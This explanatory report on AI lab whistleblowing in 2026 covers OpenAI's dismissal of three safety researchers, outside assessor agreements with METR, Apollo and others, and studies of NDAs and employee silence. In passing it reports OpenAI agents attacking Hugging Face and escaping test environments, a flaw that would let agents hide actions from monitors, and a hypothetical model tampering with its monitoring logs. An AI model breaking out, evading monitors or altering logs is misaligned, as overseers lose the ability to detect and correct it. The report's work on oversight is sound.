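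Shifting reasons often indicate a pretext, but here the shifts may partly reflect how the information emerged. The reasons given in the meetings are known only from the people who were fired. OpenAI's comments are short answers to reporters, and its spokespeople may have known more than they were allowed to say. Pachocki and the researchers also publicly agreed about monitorability, which makes a plan to silence the researchers less likely. It is still possible, since executives can share a concern in principle and resent staff who press it too hard.

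Their dissent may also have led to the firings without anyone intending to punish it. An investigator looking for the source of a story about unmonitorable designs would naturally start with people who had complained about such designs and knew Greenblatt. Balesni had revealed both facts by posting Greenblatt's proposal in Slack. Investigators would then have inspected the phones of critics but not those of other employees, and OpenAI would have discovered violations by the critics that it never looked for in anyone else. Everyone involved could have sincerely believed that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns.

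Records of how OpenAI treated everyone it questioned could help distinguish between these explanations. Suppose investigators found that ten employees had used disappearing messages with outside researchers, including Korbak and Balesni, the only prominent critics among them. If OpenAI fired only those two, the company would need to show that they had done something worse than the others, because a random choice of two people from the ten would pick them only one time in 45. If only Korbak and Balesni had such chats, firing them would look like even enforcement of the rule, provided that investigators had also inspected the phones of less critical colleagues. The Journal reported that OpenAI questioned others besides the three, but not how many, what it found or whether it punished them.

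On the evidence so far, unclear or unevenly enforced rules are the most plausible explanation for the dismissals of Korbak and Balesni. Both had some authority to speak to Greenblatt, OpenAI admits that it had not approved the channel, and nobody has identified a secret that they passed on. Evidence of a serious breach, or internal messages showing that managers wanted them gone, would change that judgement. Wang's case remains unexplained. If the access itself was not the problem, OpenAI could clarify her case considerably by telling her, even privately, what she did wrong.

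### Questions from Congress and the California suit

On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the firings. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), they asked what information the three had shared, with whom, and why sharing it was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. An honest answer to that question would provide some of the information still needed to compare the three with other employees.

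The lawmakers wanted Altman to promise that OpenAI would not fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers" whom OpenAI had fired "for sharing information with an outside AI safety group". Neither side's account fits this description. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling information, not for whistleblowing. The researchers deny sharing anything confidential and say that speaking to outside groups was part of their work.

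The letter contained 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply by then or in the weeks that followed, though it may have answered privately. A letter from members of Congress does not compel a company to respond. After earlier letters about cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, Casar complained that both companies had been unwilling to provide the requested information, and he set a new deadline of 15 September, according to his office. In the October letter, the lawmakers added that OpenAI's reply of 31 August had not mentioned earlier staff warnings about monitoring.

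California sued OpenAI three days after the October letter's deadline, but mainly over the Hugging Face attack and the company's testing practices. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Bonta blamed a company culture that he believes puts growth and speed ahead of "safety and accountability". Korbak and Balesni both helped investigate the attack, so either side might want their evidence. The case could also bring out records of OpenAI's dealings with METR, including any rules OpenAI gave its staff about what they could share and how.

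None of the three researchers appears to have sued OpenAI by December 2026. California's whistleblower laws would not protect their conversations with Greenblatt or METR, but could protect the concerns they raised with managers. Korbak and Balesni worked directly on monitoring dangerous models, so they would probably count as covered employees under SB 53. If they met the Act's other conditions and showed that their warnings probably contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired them anyway, and could no longer cite only an unspecified breach of trust.

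## Outside assessors inside the labs, autumn 2026

The three researchers OpenAI fired on 1 October feared that the company would use their dismissal to keep outsiders away. But on 16 November it announced agreements with four outside assessors. Anthropic had made a broader agreement with METR a month earlier.

These agreements could help employees who have nobody suitable to tell about a concern. An engineer who sees an alarming test result may have managers who would rather release the model, and officials at the attorney general's office may not understand her evidence. An assessor has the technical knowledge to judge the result. It also promises to keep the company's secrets, so the company can let staff show it material they could not give a journalist. The company's permission matters because no California whistleblower law protects an employee who takes confidential information to an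 assessor on her own initiative.

A lab still has to trust the assessor with its information. METR (2026) describes several precautions it takes, such as referring to a developer by a code name, restricting most of its services to pre-approved devices, and logging slips and near misses. Labs worry that an assessor's staff could take what they learn to a rival, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

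### The summer pilot and its redactions

OpenAI had already tried letting outside assessors in from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They worked on company devices that never left the building, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

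METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The summary, published on 22 October, disclosed several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

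METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings, according to the Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times reprinted. Outsiders do not know which ones. In some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could independently disclose that a company had made redactions, but CNA reported they did not have this right in the pilot. They said they expected more transparency in future.

A report on weaknesses in a monitoring system has to stay partly private. The evaluators said they had not intended the pilot to provide full public transparency, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which summarises a CNBC report. But a reader of the summary could not tell whether OpenAI had removed technical details or an embarrassing conclusion.

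### Anthropic's agreement with METR

A month after the pilot ended, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into his company, and Sam Altman then made the same promise. The terms were hard to negotiate. In mid-October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that the findings would reveal trade secrets.

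On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR "employee-like access". The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Instead, it would let evaluators see this information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

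Six METR employees received company hardware, office space, and access to internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing a TechCrunch article, reports that Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, the effort to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. Anthropic employees can therefore assume that they may talk to METR unless the subject is on a list of exceptions.

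The exceptions include customer data, legally privileged information and model architectures. Anthropic said architectures had a high risk of leaking, but this exception covers the subject that most worried the researchers fired by OpenAI. If an Anthropic engineer wrote the memo imagined earlier, about a design that hides a model's reasoning, she could probably give METR her argument about the danger and the record of what managers knew. She would have to leave out the page explaining the design. METR could still test a finished model and find its reasoning hard to follow, but it would struggle to warn anyone before Anthropic had trained the model.

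METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require only narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them as long as it does not reveal what was removed, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. These terms are a major improvement on those of the OpenAI pilot, because readers can learn that something is missing and whether METR thinks Anthropic had a good reason to remove it.

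Anthropic compared the arrangement to the way regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Unlike a bank, which does not choose its regulator, Anthropic chose METR. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Anthropic's encouragement to share information is useful, but it does not guarantee that managers will never learn who spoke.

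No other evaluator has METR's level of access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information, can publish without approval, and have the same right as METR to challenge redactions.

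### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI divided its assessments among Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce examines how well companies test their own models, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. These details come from Thezvi, who quotes the announcements at length.

| Assessor | Subject | Extent | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
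| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase, with a separate assessment of monitoring still to be agreed | Findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
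| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, to find and correct problems | A team of embedded researchers | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Depending on the assessment, OpenAI will give assessors access to source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and model checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying this would help assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". Checkpoints are especially useful because a model may start to misbehave long before release.

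Apollo's assignment is the closest to the concerns of the three dismissed researchers. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it will investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. It will test four claims: that training does not reward such subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind it (monitorability).

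Apollo can see relevant code, datasets and training results, and can put its own questions to checkpoints. Its access is limited to the agreed claims and to particular models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The intellectual property exception could also hinder Apollo's assessment, since Apollo may need to know about a model's design to judge whether the model's hidden reasoning is detectable.

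OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope of METR's work was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The proposal was for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. METR had also wanted to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI signed with METR even though METR had by then hired Ryan Greenblatt, whom OpenAI's investigators reportedly suspected of a leak. Greenblatt denies the accusation.

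Goodfire's work looks more like technical help than an independent assessment. Thezvi likens it to contract work and cites The Information's report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an offer Goodfire reportedly turned down. Goodfire's researchers may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an employee who wants her managers investigated would do better to approach one of the other outside groups.

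### Who may talk to an assessor

Conversations with staff can save assessors a great deal of time. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR's team spent six days on site during the Hugging Face inquiry and had so much material to review that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. An employee who knew which logs were relevant could have helped the team more than additional documents.

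Under the November agreement, OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can speak with, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else contacts an assessor, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that person, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce can also speak only to researchers OpenAI has approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all.

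She also said none of them has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. An assessor under the new rules would not have seen the channel where Mikita Balesni shared Greenblatt's proposal. The assessor would have learned of the proposal only if an approved employee mentioned it or OpenAI handed over a document that included it.

Apollo can publish what an approved employee says only if OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement, called an attestation, or if Apollo can establish the fact independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

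OpenAI has some good arguments for these rules. One employee may misunderstand a test or not know that a colleague has repeated it, and checking the claim with the company could prevent an embarrassing error. Slack also contains personal remarks and unrelated secrets. A list of approved people is clearer than the rules Tomek Korbak worked under, since an employee on the list knows she has permission to speak.

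The list also makes the risk of speaking clearer to employees who are not on it. They may include the people most likely to know about a problem that managers want to hide, and they cannot have a proper conversation with Apollo without the company knowing first. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. His account is second-hand and he is in a dispute with OpenAI, but an employee who had watched the October firings would have an obvious reason to hesitate.

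### An employee reports a withheld test

Imagine that OpenAI gives Apollo the results of nine tests on a model and leaves out a tenth, in which the model tampered with its monitoring logs in 15% of runs. An engineer who helped run the tenth test is not on the approved list. She meets an Apollo assessor in the office kitchen and tells him, "You haven't seen all the results."

If an OpenAI employee mentions a test to an Apollo assessor, he can listen, but he has to involve OpenAI before asking which test she means. Apollo can ask OpenAI to approve her for an interview, but could hardly do so without identifying her. It might protect her better by asking for a complete list of tests without mentioning the conversation, but only if the rules let it do so without first reporting that she spoke to the assessor. If only five people ran the test she mentioned, even a carefully worded request could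 make them suspects.

If OpenAI decides to hand over the result, Apollo can use the test as evidence in its report, although OpenAI may ask it to redact the details. Readers might then learn that training had encouraged the model to subvert its controls but not see the numbers behind that conclusion. Apollo could explain how the redaction affected its findings and how far readers could assess them.

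OpenAI can refuse only for one of the permitted reasons. It could argue that the test would reveal a secret design or that it concerned a model outside the agreed scope, but it could not withhold the result just because it looks bad. Apollo would still have difficulty challenging an intellectual property claim without seeing the material, and the same document can contain both a real secret and an embarrassing result.

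Apollo can also try to confirm the tampering independently by running a similar test on a checkpoint. If the model tampered in 15% of runs, 50 runs would almost certainly reveal it, but if it tampered only once in 1,000 runs, 500 runs would have about a 39% chance of catching it. Apollo would also need access to the right checkpoint and a good idea of how the original test worked, which the engineer could have explained in a few minutes.

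If Apollo can't reproduce the result and asks OpenAI for an attestation, OpenAI would have to confirm the engineer's claim or decline. Declining would hurt OpenAI because Apollo can tell the public about it. But Apollo could not publish the engineer's claim. Its report might say that OpenAI had declined to confirm information relevant to whether training encouraged subversion, and that Apollo was therefore less confident in its conclusion. Readers would know that information was missing, but not that the model had tampered with its logs.

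Apollo's right to explain these limits is the main protection against a misleading report. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood could not even disclose the redactions independently. The right helps the engineer much less. She has identified herself to the company and may have broken its rules on unauthorised disclosure, and the public still does not know what she found.

At Anthropic, she would not need to be on an approved list, and METR could ask her follow-up questions immediately. METR could then publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, subject to the permitted redactions. But if the test exposed details of the model's architecture, she would have to leave those out of the conversation.

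### Altman's pledge and what OpenAI delivered

Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". The phrase is vague because employees' access varies, and an assessor with the same access as a randomly chosen engineer might see very little of a secret project. According to Mother Jones, METR suggested a more useful standard in October, saying that assessors should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee "studying similar questions". Anthropic's comparison with its risk assessment teams is close to this standard.

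OpenAI's agreements fall short of that standard. An employee who studied misalignment would not normally lose access to Slack or need approval to speak to a colleague. Von Arx asked people to imagine being an employee who could discuss company information only with "whitelisted coworkers". Korbak concluded that Altman's post had been "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He argued that embedded auditing could work only if auditors had the same access as employees, rather than being hired for a specific job.

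Balesni said that in the week he left OpenAI, he saw outside assessors negotiating for small improvements in access that were "not even close" to what Altman had promised. Both men have a grievance against the company, but the published terms support their main criticism. Mother Jones also criticised OpenAI for approving the members of some assessment teams and giving each organisation different terms. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but the restrictions the magazine describes do not depend on its opinion of OpenAI.

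Apollo Research had asked for broader terms. On 29 September it wrote in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that meaningful testing required "employee-equivalent access". A day later, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if assessors lacked access or resources, or if companies gave little weight to their findings. Seven weeks later it accepted the narrower terms and called the pilot an ambitious first step. Assessors have limited bargaining power because a lab can choose someone else, and Apollo may have judged that it would learn more by working inside OpenAI on poor terms than by staying outside.

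OpenAI replied that no standard yet existed for embedded evaluations and that it expected to "deepen these relationships over time". It told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the list, and that they had a way to get statements from OpenAI about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

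Companies and assessors have not agreed on a standard, but that does not explain why OpenAI chose tighter limits on conversation. It could already see Anthropic's agreement with METR, METR's own proposal, and Apollo's principles. OpenAI's terms for Apollo are still better in one respect than Anthropic's terms for SecureBio, which needs permission to publish. If OpenAI means to deepen its relationships, it could start by letting any employee speak to an assessor in private, while keeping its right to redact genuine trade secrets from the published report.

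OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact that six companies signed in September. Thezvi noted that the company did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. He welcomed the assessments and considered the four organisations credible, but pointed out that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If an employee discovers that OpenAI has broken a promise in its safety framework, the assessors may therefore have no mandate to investigate.

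## Evidence on whether secrecy terms silence employees

Outside assessors depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Critics of the labs often say that secrecy terms make employees less willing, but few people have tried to measure this. The number of employees who speak out doesn't show how many stay silent. If one lab has 60 worried employees and another has 500, of whom 50 speak out at each, then 10 are silent at the first lab and 450 at the second. To find out what a contract does, researchers need to see how employees behave when it becomes less binding.

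### When states weakened confidentiality agreements

In 2019 and 2020, new laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois made such a test possible by limiting employers' power to use contracts to conceal unlawful conduct at work. The laws followed the #MeToo movement, which had shown how companies used NDAs to hide sexual harassment. In *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026) studied what workers then wrote about their employers on Glassdoor, a website where current and former staff rate companies and list the pros and cons of working there.

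An earlier version of the paper, *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022), explains the design. NDAs cover about 41% of workers in construction and 70% in professional, scientific and technical services. If the laws freed people to speak, reviews should have changed most in the industries that used NDAs most, and only in the three states. Suppose that ratings in California fell by 0.2 stars more in those industries than in others, while in states that kept their old laws they fell by only 0.05 stars more. The estimated effect of the California law would be the difference, a drop of 0.15 stars.

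The average rating fell by about 6%, or about 0.2 stars for a company rated 3.5 out of five, according to *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), a summary from the Upjohn Institute, where Sojourner works. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%. Reviewers wrote about 8% more under "Cons" but no more under "Pros", so they had not simply started writing more about everything.

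Sockin and colleagues conclude that workers were reporting experiences they had previously kept to themselves. They think it unlikely that workplaces became worse at the same time, because the laws made bad behaviour harder to hide and probably discouraged it. In the 2022 version, reviewers also became 20% less likely to conceal details about themselves, such as their job title, which suggests they were less afraid of retaliation.

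Some of the change came from publicity rather than the laws. Sockin and colleagues attributed 20–30% of the effects on ratings and concealment to news coverage of NDAs, and they found a similar but temporary effect after the Harvey Weinstein scandal, more than a year before the laws passed. Publicity also makes it hard to learn much from OpenAI's withdrawal of its exit terms in May 2024. Several former employees signed the "right to warn" letter less than two weeks later. The company had just released many people from their promises, but the news stories that forced this had also drawn attention to the subject and angered some of the people involved.

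Going to a journalist is closer to what a lab fears than writing a Glassdoor review. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that the business press published more about affected companies, relative to a control group, after state laws weakened NDAs covering misconduct. The extra articles were mostly about legal issues and corporate social responsibility. Coverage also became more negative and moved share prices more, which suggests that it contained information investors did not already have. The increase was concentrated among companies with large workforces and high media visibility. AI labs are highly visible, but their workforces are small compared with those of the largest American employers.

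Silence may also let problems continue. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an early draft of a study of similar laws, reports that workplace safety and other working conditions improved after the laws took effect.

These studies make it likely that broad secrecy terms keep some AI lab employees quiet too, but they cannot show how many. A Glassdoor review takes a few minutes and describes something the reviewer experienced directly. A warning about a model may require technical evidence, and only a few colleagues may have been able to write it. The penalty at OpenAI was also potentially far larger than most reviewers face, which could make the effect stronger. But lab researchers are well paid and can more easily afford a lawyer or find another job.

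The state laws also freed people to discuss unlawful acts, but many concerns about AI involve legal decisions. California's law was already in force when OpenAI's exit terms became public, and it did not give former employees a general right to describe a dangerous but lawful training plan.

### Stock options and whistleblowing

The evidence about equity is less direct. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, studied companies accused of misstating their accounts. Options give employees the right to buy shares at a fixed price, so the options lose value if a scandal lowers the share price. An employee who holds many options has a reason to keep quiet about a fraud, even if nobody threatens to take the options away.

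According to Fortune (2017), Call and colleagues' sample contained 663 firms that faced litigation over alleged misreporting between 1996 and 2011, and these firms issued 14% more stock options during the periods of alleged misreporting. The researchers compared these grants with other firms' grants and with the same firms' grants in other years. Among the firms accused of misreporting, those that granted more options to ordinary employees were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations.

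The results are consistent with a plan to buy silence, but the researchers could not observe what managers intended. A published critique, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, calls the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects. A fast-growing company, for instance, might grant more options to attract staff and also face more pressure to exaggerate its profits. The sample also includes only companies that somebody eventually accused, so it leaves out any fraud that employees kept secret.

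The incentive could be stronger at an AI lab, because equity can make up most of an employee's wealth, as Daniel Kokotajlo estimated it did for him, and the company has had considerable control over who may sell it. But exposing fraud usually lowers a company's value, whereas warning that its model is dangerously capable might not, and could even convince some investors that the technology is powerful. Someone who reports a specific failure that could delay a release is more like the employees Call and colleagues studied.

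The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to list on the stock market within a year. Before a listing, employees have an unusually strong reason to avoid hurting the company's valuation. After it, once any restrictions on early sales end, they could sell their shares without waiting for a company-run offer, so threatening to exclude critics from those offers would deter them much less.

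### What AI staff say about reporting channels

Surveys could show more directly whether lab employees hold back, but the existing ones are weak. AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, asked employees of frontier labs about the obstacles they faced. Podcast host Nathan Labenz described the results when he introduced The Cognitive Revolution episode *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview with AIWI's founder. Most respondents did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, and about half doubted they could tell whether something they saw was a serious cause for concern. None was confident that regulators would understand a concern or act on it effectively, and more than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.

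Labenz did not say how many people answered, and a unanimous result from 15 people is much weaker evidence than one from 500. AIWI also had an interest in the results, since it offers the kind of help that respondents lacked. Labenz is a donor and volunteer. He says OpenAI dismissed him from its GPT-4 testing programme after he took concerns about the quality of the testing to the board.

Still, the answers suggest that contracts are only part of the problem. Even if a lab cancelled every non-disparagement clause, an employee may say nothing because she cannot tell whether a test result is alarming, or because she expects a regulator to misunderstand her.

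AIWI has developed a larger survey with Coventry University for staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft AI. It covers what concerns they might raise, what stops them, and which channels they would use. All the questions are optional, including the one about their employer. To exclude outsiders, the survey includes questions about details that only lab staff are likely to know. AIWI plans to publish a report but does not appear to have released any results yet.

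Even with good safeguards, the sample may not represent lab employees as a whole. People with a grievance have more reason to take part, while the most frightened employees may not trust any survey, however anonymous. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

In October, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a Movchan Agency poll in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing equity or vesting.

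Movchan is a commercial agency, and it polled AI workers generally rather than staff at frontier labs. The question was also broad enough that someone who did not correct a colleague's optimistic accuracy figure would count as silent, as would someone who hid a dangerous test result. The silence took place inside the company, where confidentiality agreements normally let people discuss their work, so the poll, if roughly right, is evidence about careers and equity more than about secrecy terms.

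### The open dissent of 2026

Many lab employees spoke publicly in 2026. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". According to The Irish Times, one Anthropic employee responded in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", and added that it was now "just public-facing". Another thought it was good that Coxon had taken the group chat public.

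These messages show that some staff privately held similar views before Coxon published his. They may have kept quiet because of fear or their contracts, but they may also have been loyal, disliked publicity, or believed they could achieve more by persuading managers. After he resigned, employees at several labs discussed how to organise, and some urged senior executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place.

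Others signed "Pacing the Frontier", the petition for slower AI development that had 394 signatories from OpenAI by the fired researchers' count. Signing alongside hundreds of others is less risky than resigning, since a company can hardly fire everyone who signs. Still, the number is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI's staff are afraid to disagree with the company.

The three researchers had also criticised the industry under their own names. Jasmine Wang, for example, responded to Coxon's resignation by writing that it was "hard to overstate how dangerous speeding towards RSI is" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*). RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves. In June 2024, by contrast, all four current OpenAI employees who signed the "right to warn" letter did so anonymously.

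Palisade Research, a non-profit, then published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site smartmania.cz, reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at at least 10%. His colleague Mary Phuong encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab paid her salary. Palisade acknowledged that its sample was not representative. It had approached people through its own contacts, and safety team members were overrepresented.

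Lab employees can therefore say in public that their employers are taking terrible risks, and some who do so keep their jobs. But most of these statements are opinions about the future. A researcher can post that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone without revealing anything about her company. Her ordinary confidentiality duties still keep her from posting claims about its models that outsiders could check, such as that last week's model switched off its monitoring in three out of 20 tests.

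The cases AIWI has collected fit this distinction fairly well. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22. In 16 of those, insiders at AI and technology companies spoke anonymously through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI found the anonymous insiders' concerns, if anything, "more operationally specific" than those of the six named whistleblowers. In one case, insiders said that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days, and that testers had examined earlier versions rather than the released ones.

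That disclosure also shows that confidentiality does not stop every leak. But a collection of public cases cannot include people who keep a problem to themselves, so AIWI's figures do not measure how common silence is. Named sources also sometimes disclose specific facts. Frances Haugen, one of the six named whistleblowers, disclosed internal Facebook documents, though she worked for a social media company rather than a frontier lab.

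OpenAI's security incidents also suggest that open debate among employees doesn't guarantee full disclosure. In their commentary on the firings, Koch and two co-authors wrote that the company kept at least one attack by its agents quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many employees were aware of that attack, or whether any of them wanted to reveal it. But the public depended on outsiders to learn of it, even though it heard a great deal about what OpenAI's staff feared.

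### Two warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Some concerns reach the right people but change nothing. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say they feared the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, a New York Times report by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, who saw the messages. In the version syndicated in DT Next, the workers added that OpenAI introduced no further security protocols in response.

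Later evidence supports their general concern. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. According to Constantin, OpenAI said in October that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The replay suggests that the employees had identified a weakness that OpenAI could have reduced. It does not prove that better monitoring would have prevented the breach, because an attack is easier to detect when engineers already know what it looked like.

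Hindsight may make the executives look more careless than they were. A large lab probably receives many warnings, and people remember the ones that come true. If 40 employees had each asked for a delay over a different problem, executives reading the two emails could not have known which warnings would come true. They could still have checked whether the monitoring was adequate, but the reply the reporters described was about the release schedule. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the newspaper that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but recognised "a need to move faster".

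No secrecy term stopped the two employees from making their case to the people in charge. A better hotline might not have helped unless it had led to someone who could delay the tests. Secrecy made a difference after the executives had answered, because the employees were not authorised to speak publicly. Their warning became known only after the attack, through a newspaper that did not name them. If they had been free to show the emails to an independent expert in the spring, an expert with no release date to meet could have assessed the problem while there was still time to fix it.

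### Fear after the October firings

In August, Sayidali and colleagues argued that OpenAI's firing of a safety executive in January could lead her coworkers to keep their own concerns private, whatever the real reason for the dismissal. They wrote that almost nobody could prove the firing was retaliation, and that this was "its own message to everyone still inside the company". The argument is plausible, but they did not measure how her coworkers reacted.

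The evidence about the October firings is similar, consisting mainly of what the fired researchers have said about their former colleagues' fears. Movchan's poll appeared later in October, but it was not a survey of OpenAI's staff, so it cannot show whether the firings changed anyone's behaviour there.

To measure a change, researchers would need to know how often OpenAI employees raised concerns or contacted outside experts before and after October. OpenAI could count the reports to its Integrity Line, and assessors could count the employees who approach them. But reports might fall because employees were afraid or because the company had fixed more of its problems, so someone would also have to ask employees in confidence what they had decided not to say. Nobody has published such figures, and the claim that the firings frightened OpenAI's staff is based on testimony.

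## How to tell information security from suppression

A company can say it dismissed someone for mishandling sensitive information whether it has caught a spy or wants to get rid of a critic. To tell the two apart, outsiders need some idea of what an employee with a serious concern should be free to do, and writers on AI labs disagree about that.

### Where a concern should go

In June 2024, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI criticised the "right to warn" letter in posts that thezvi collected, arguing that confidential matters should stay inside the company. He accepted that whistleblower protections are necessary. But he thought that disclosing a frontier lab's confidential information could be "outright dangerous", however good the motive, and that the letter would let safety staff do it whenever they judged it right. He also described an unwritten bargain in which lab leaders allowed staff to talk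 publicly about whether AI might kill everyone, and even supported them, as long as they kept the company's secrets. He expected that if safety researchers broke that condition, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings.

This argument concerns safety as well as profit, because a researcher who is not in the meeting cannot object to the launch. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had brought her into launch discussions knowing she might delay a release, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience suggests that product teams can tolerate internal objections, but it does not address Achiam's worry about someone who takes an objection outside the company.

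European human rights law also favours internal reporting, though with exceptions. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (February 2023), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of an employee of the accounting firm PwC who had leaked documents about its clients' tax arrangements. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court confirmed that reporting to superiors is in principle the best way to reconcile an employee's duty of loyalty with the public interest. But it did not expect Halet to have done so because, as the law firm DeBandt explains, the tax practices were legal and the court saw no reason for him to ask his managers to stop them. An engineer who objects to a lawful model design that executives have already approved is in a similar position, though executives may be more willing to reconsider a design than an accounting firm is to give up its ordinary business.

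Internal channels also leave the company to judge itself. Jacob Hilton, who signed the letter, argued that the public has no good way to tell whether a lab is keeping its voluntary safety commitments. Koch and his co-authors wrote that under self-policing, a lab "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". They pointed out that OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face announced the breach.

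Saunders writes in his commentary that "trust is a poor way to relate to any corporation", so he would send such concerns to an independent body with the expertise to judge them and a duty to protect the company's secrets. The employee could then show her evidence to someone with no stake in the release, without it appearing in a newspaper. Thezvi takes confidentiality very seriously but still wants something similar, ideally a regulator that could receive the information in confidence if the company's own procedure failed.

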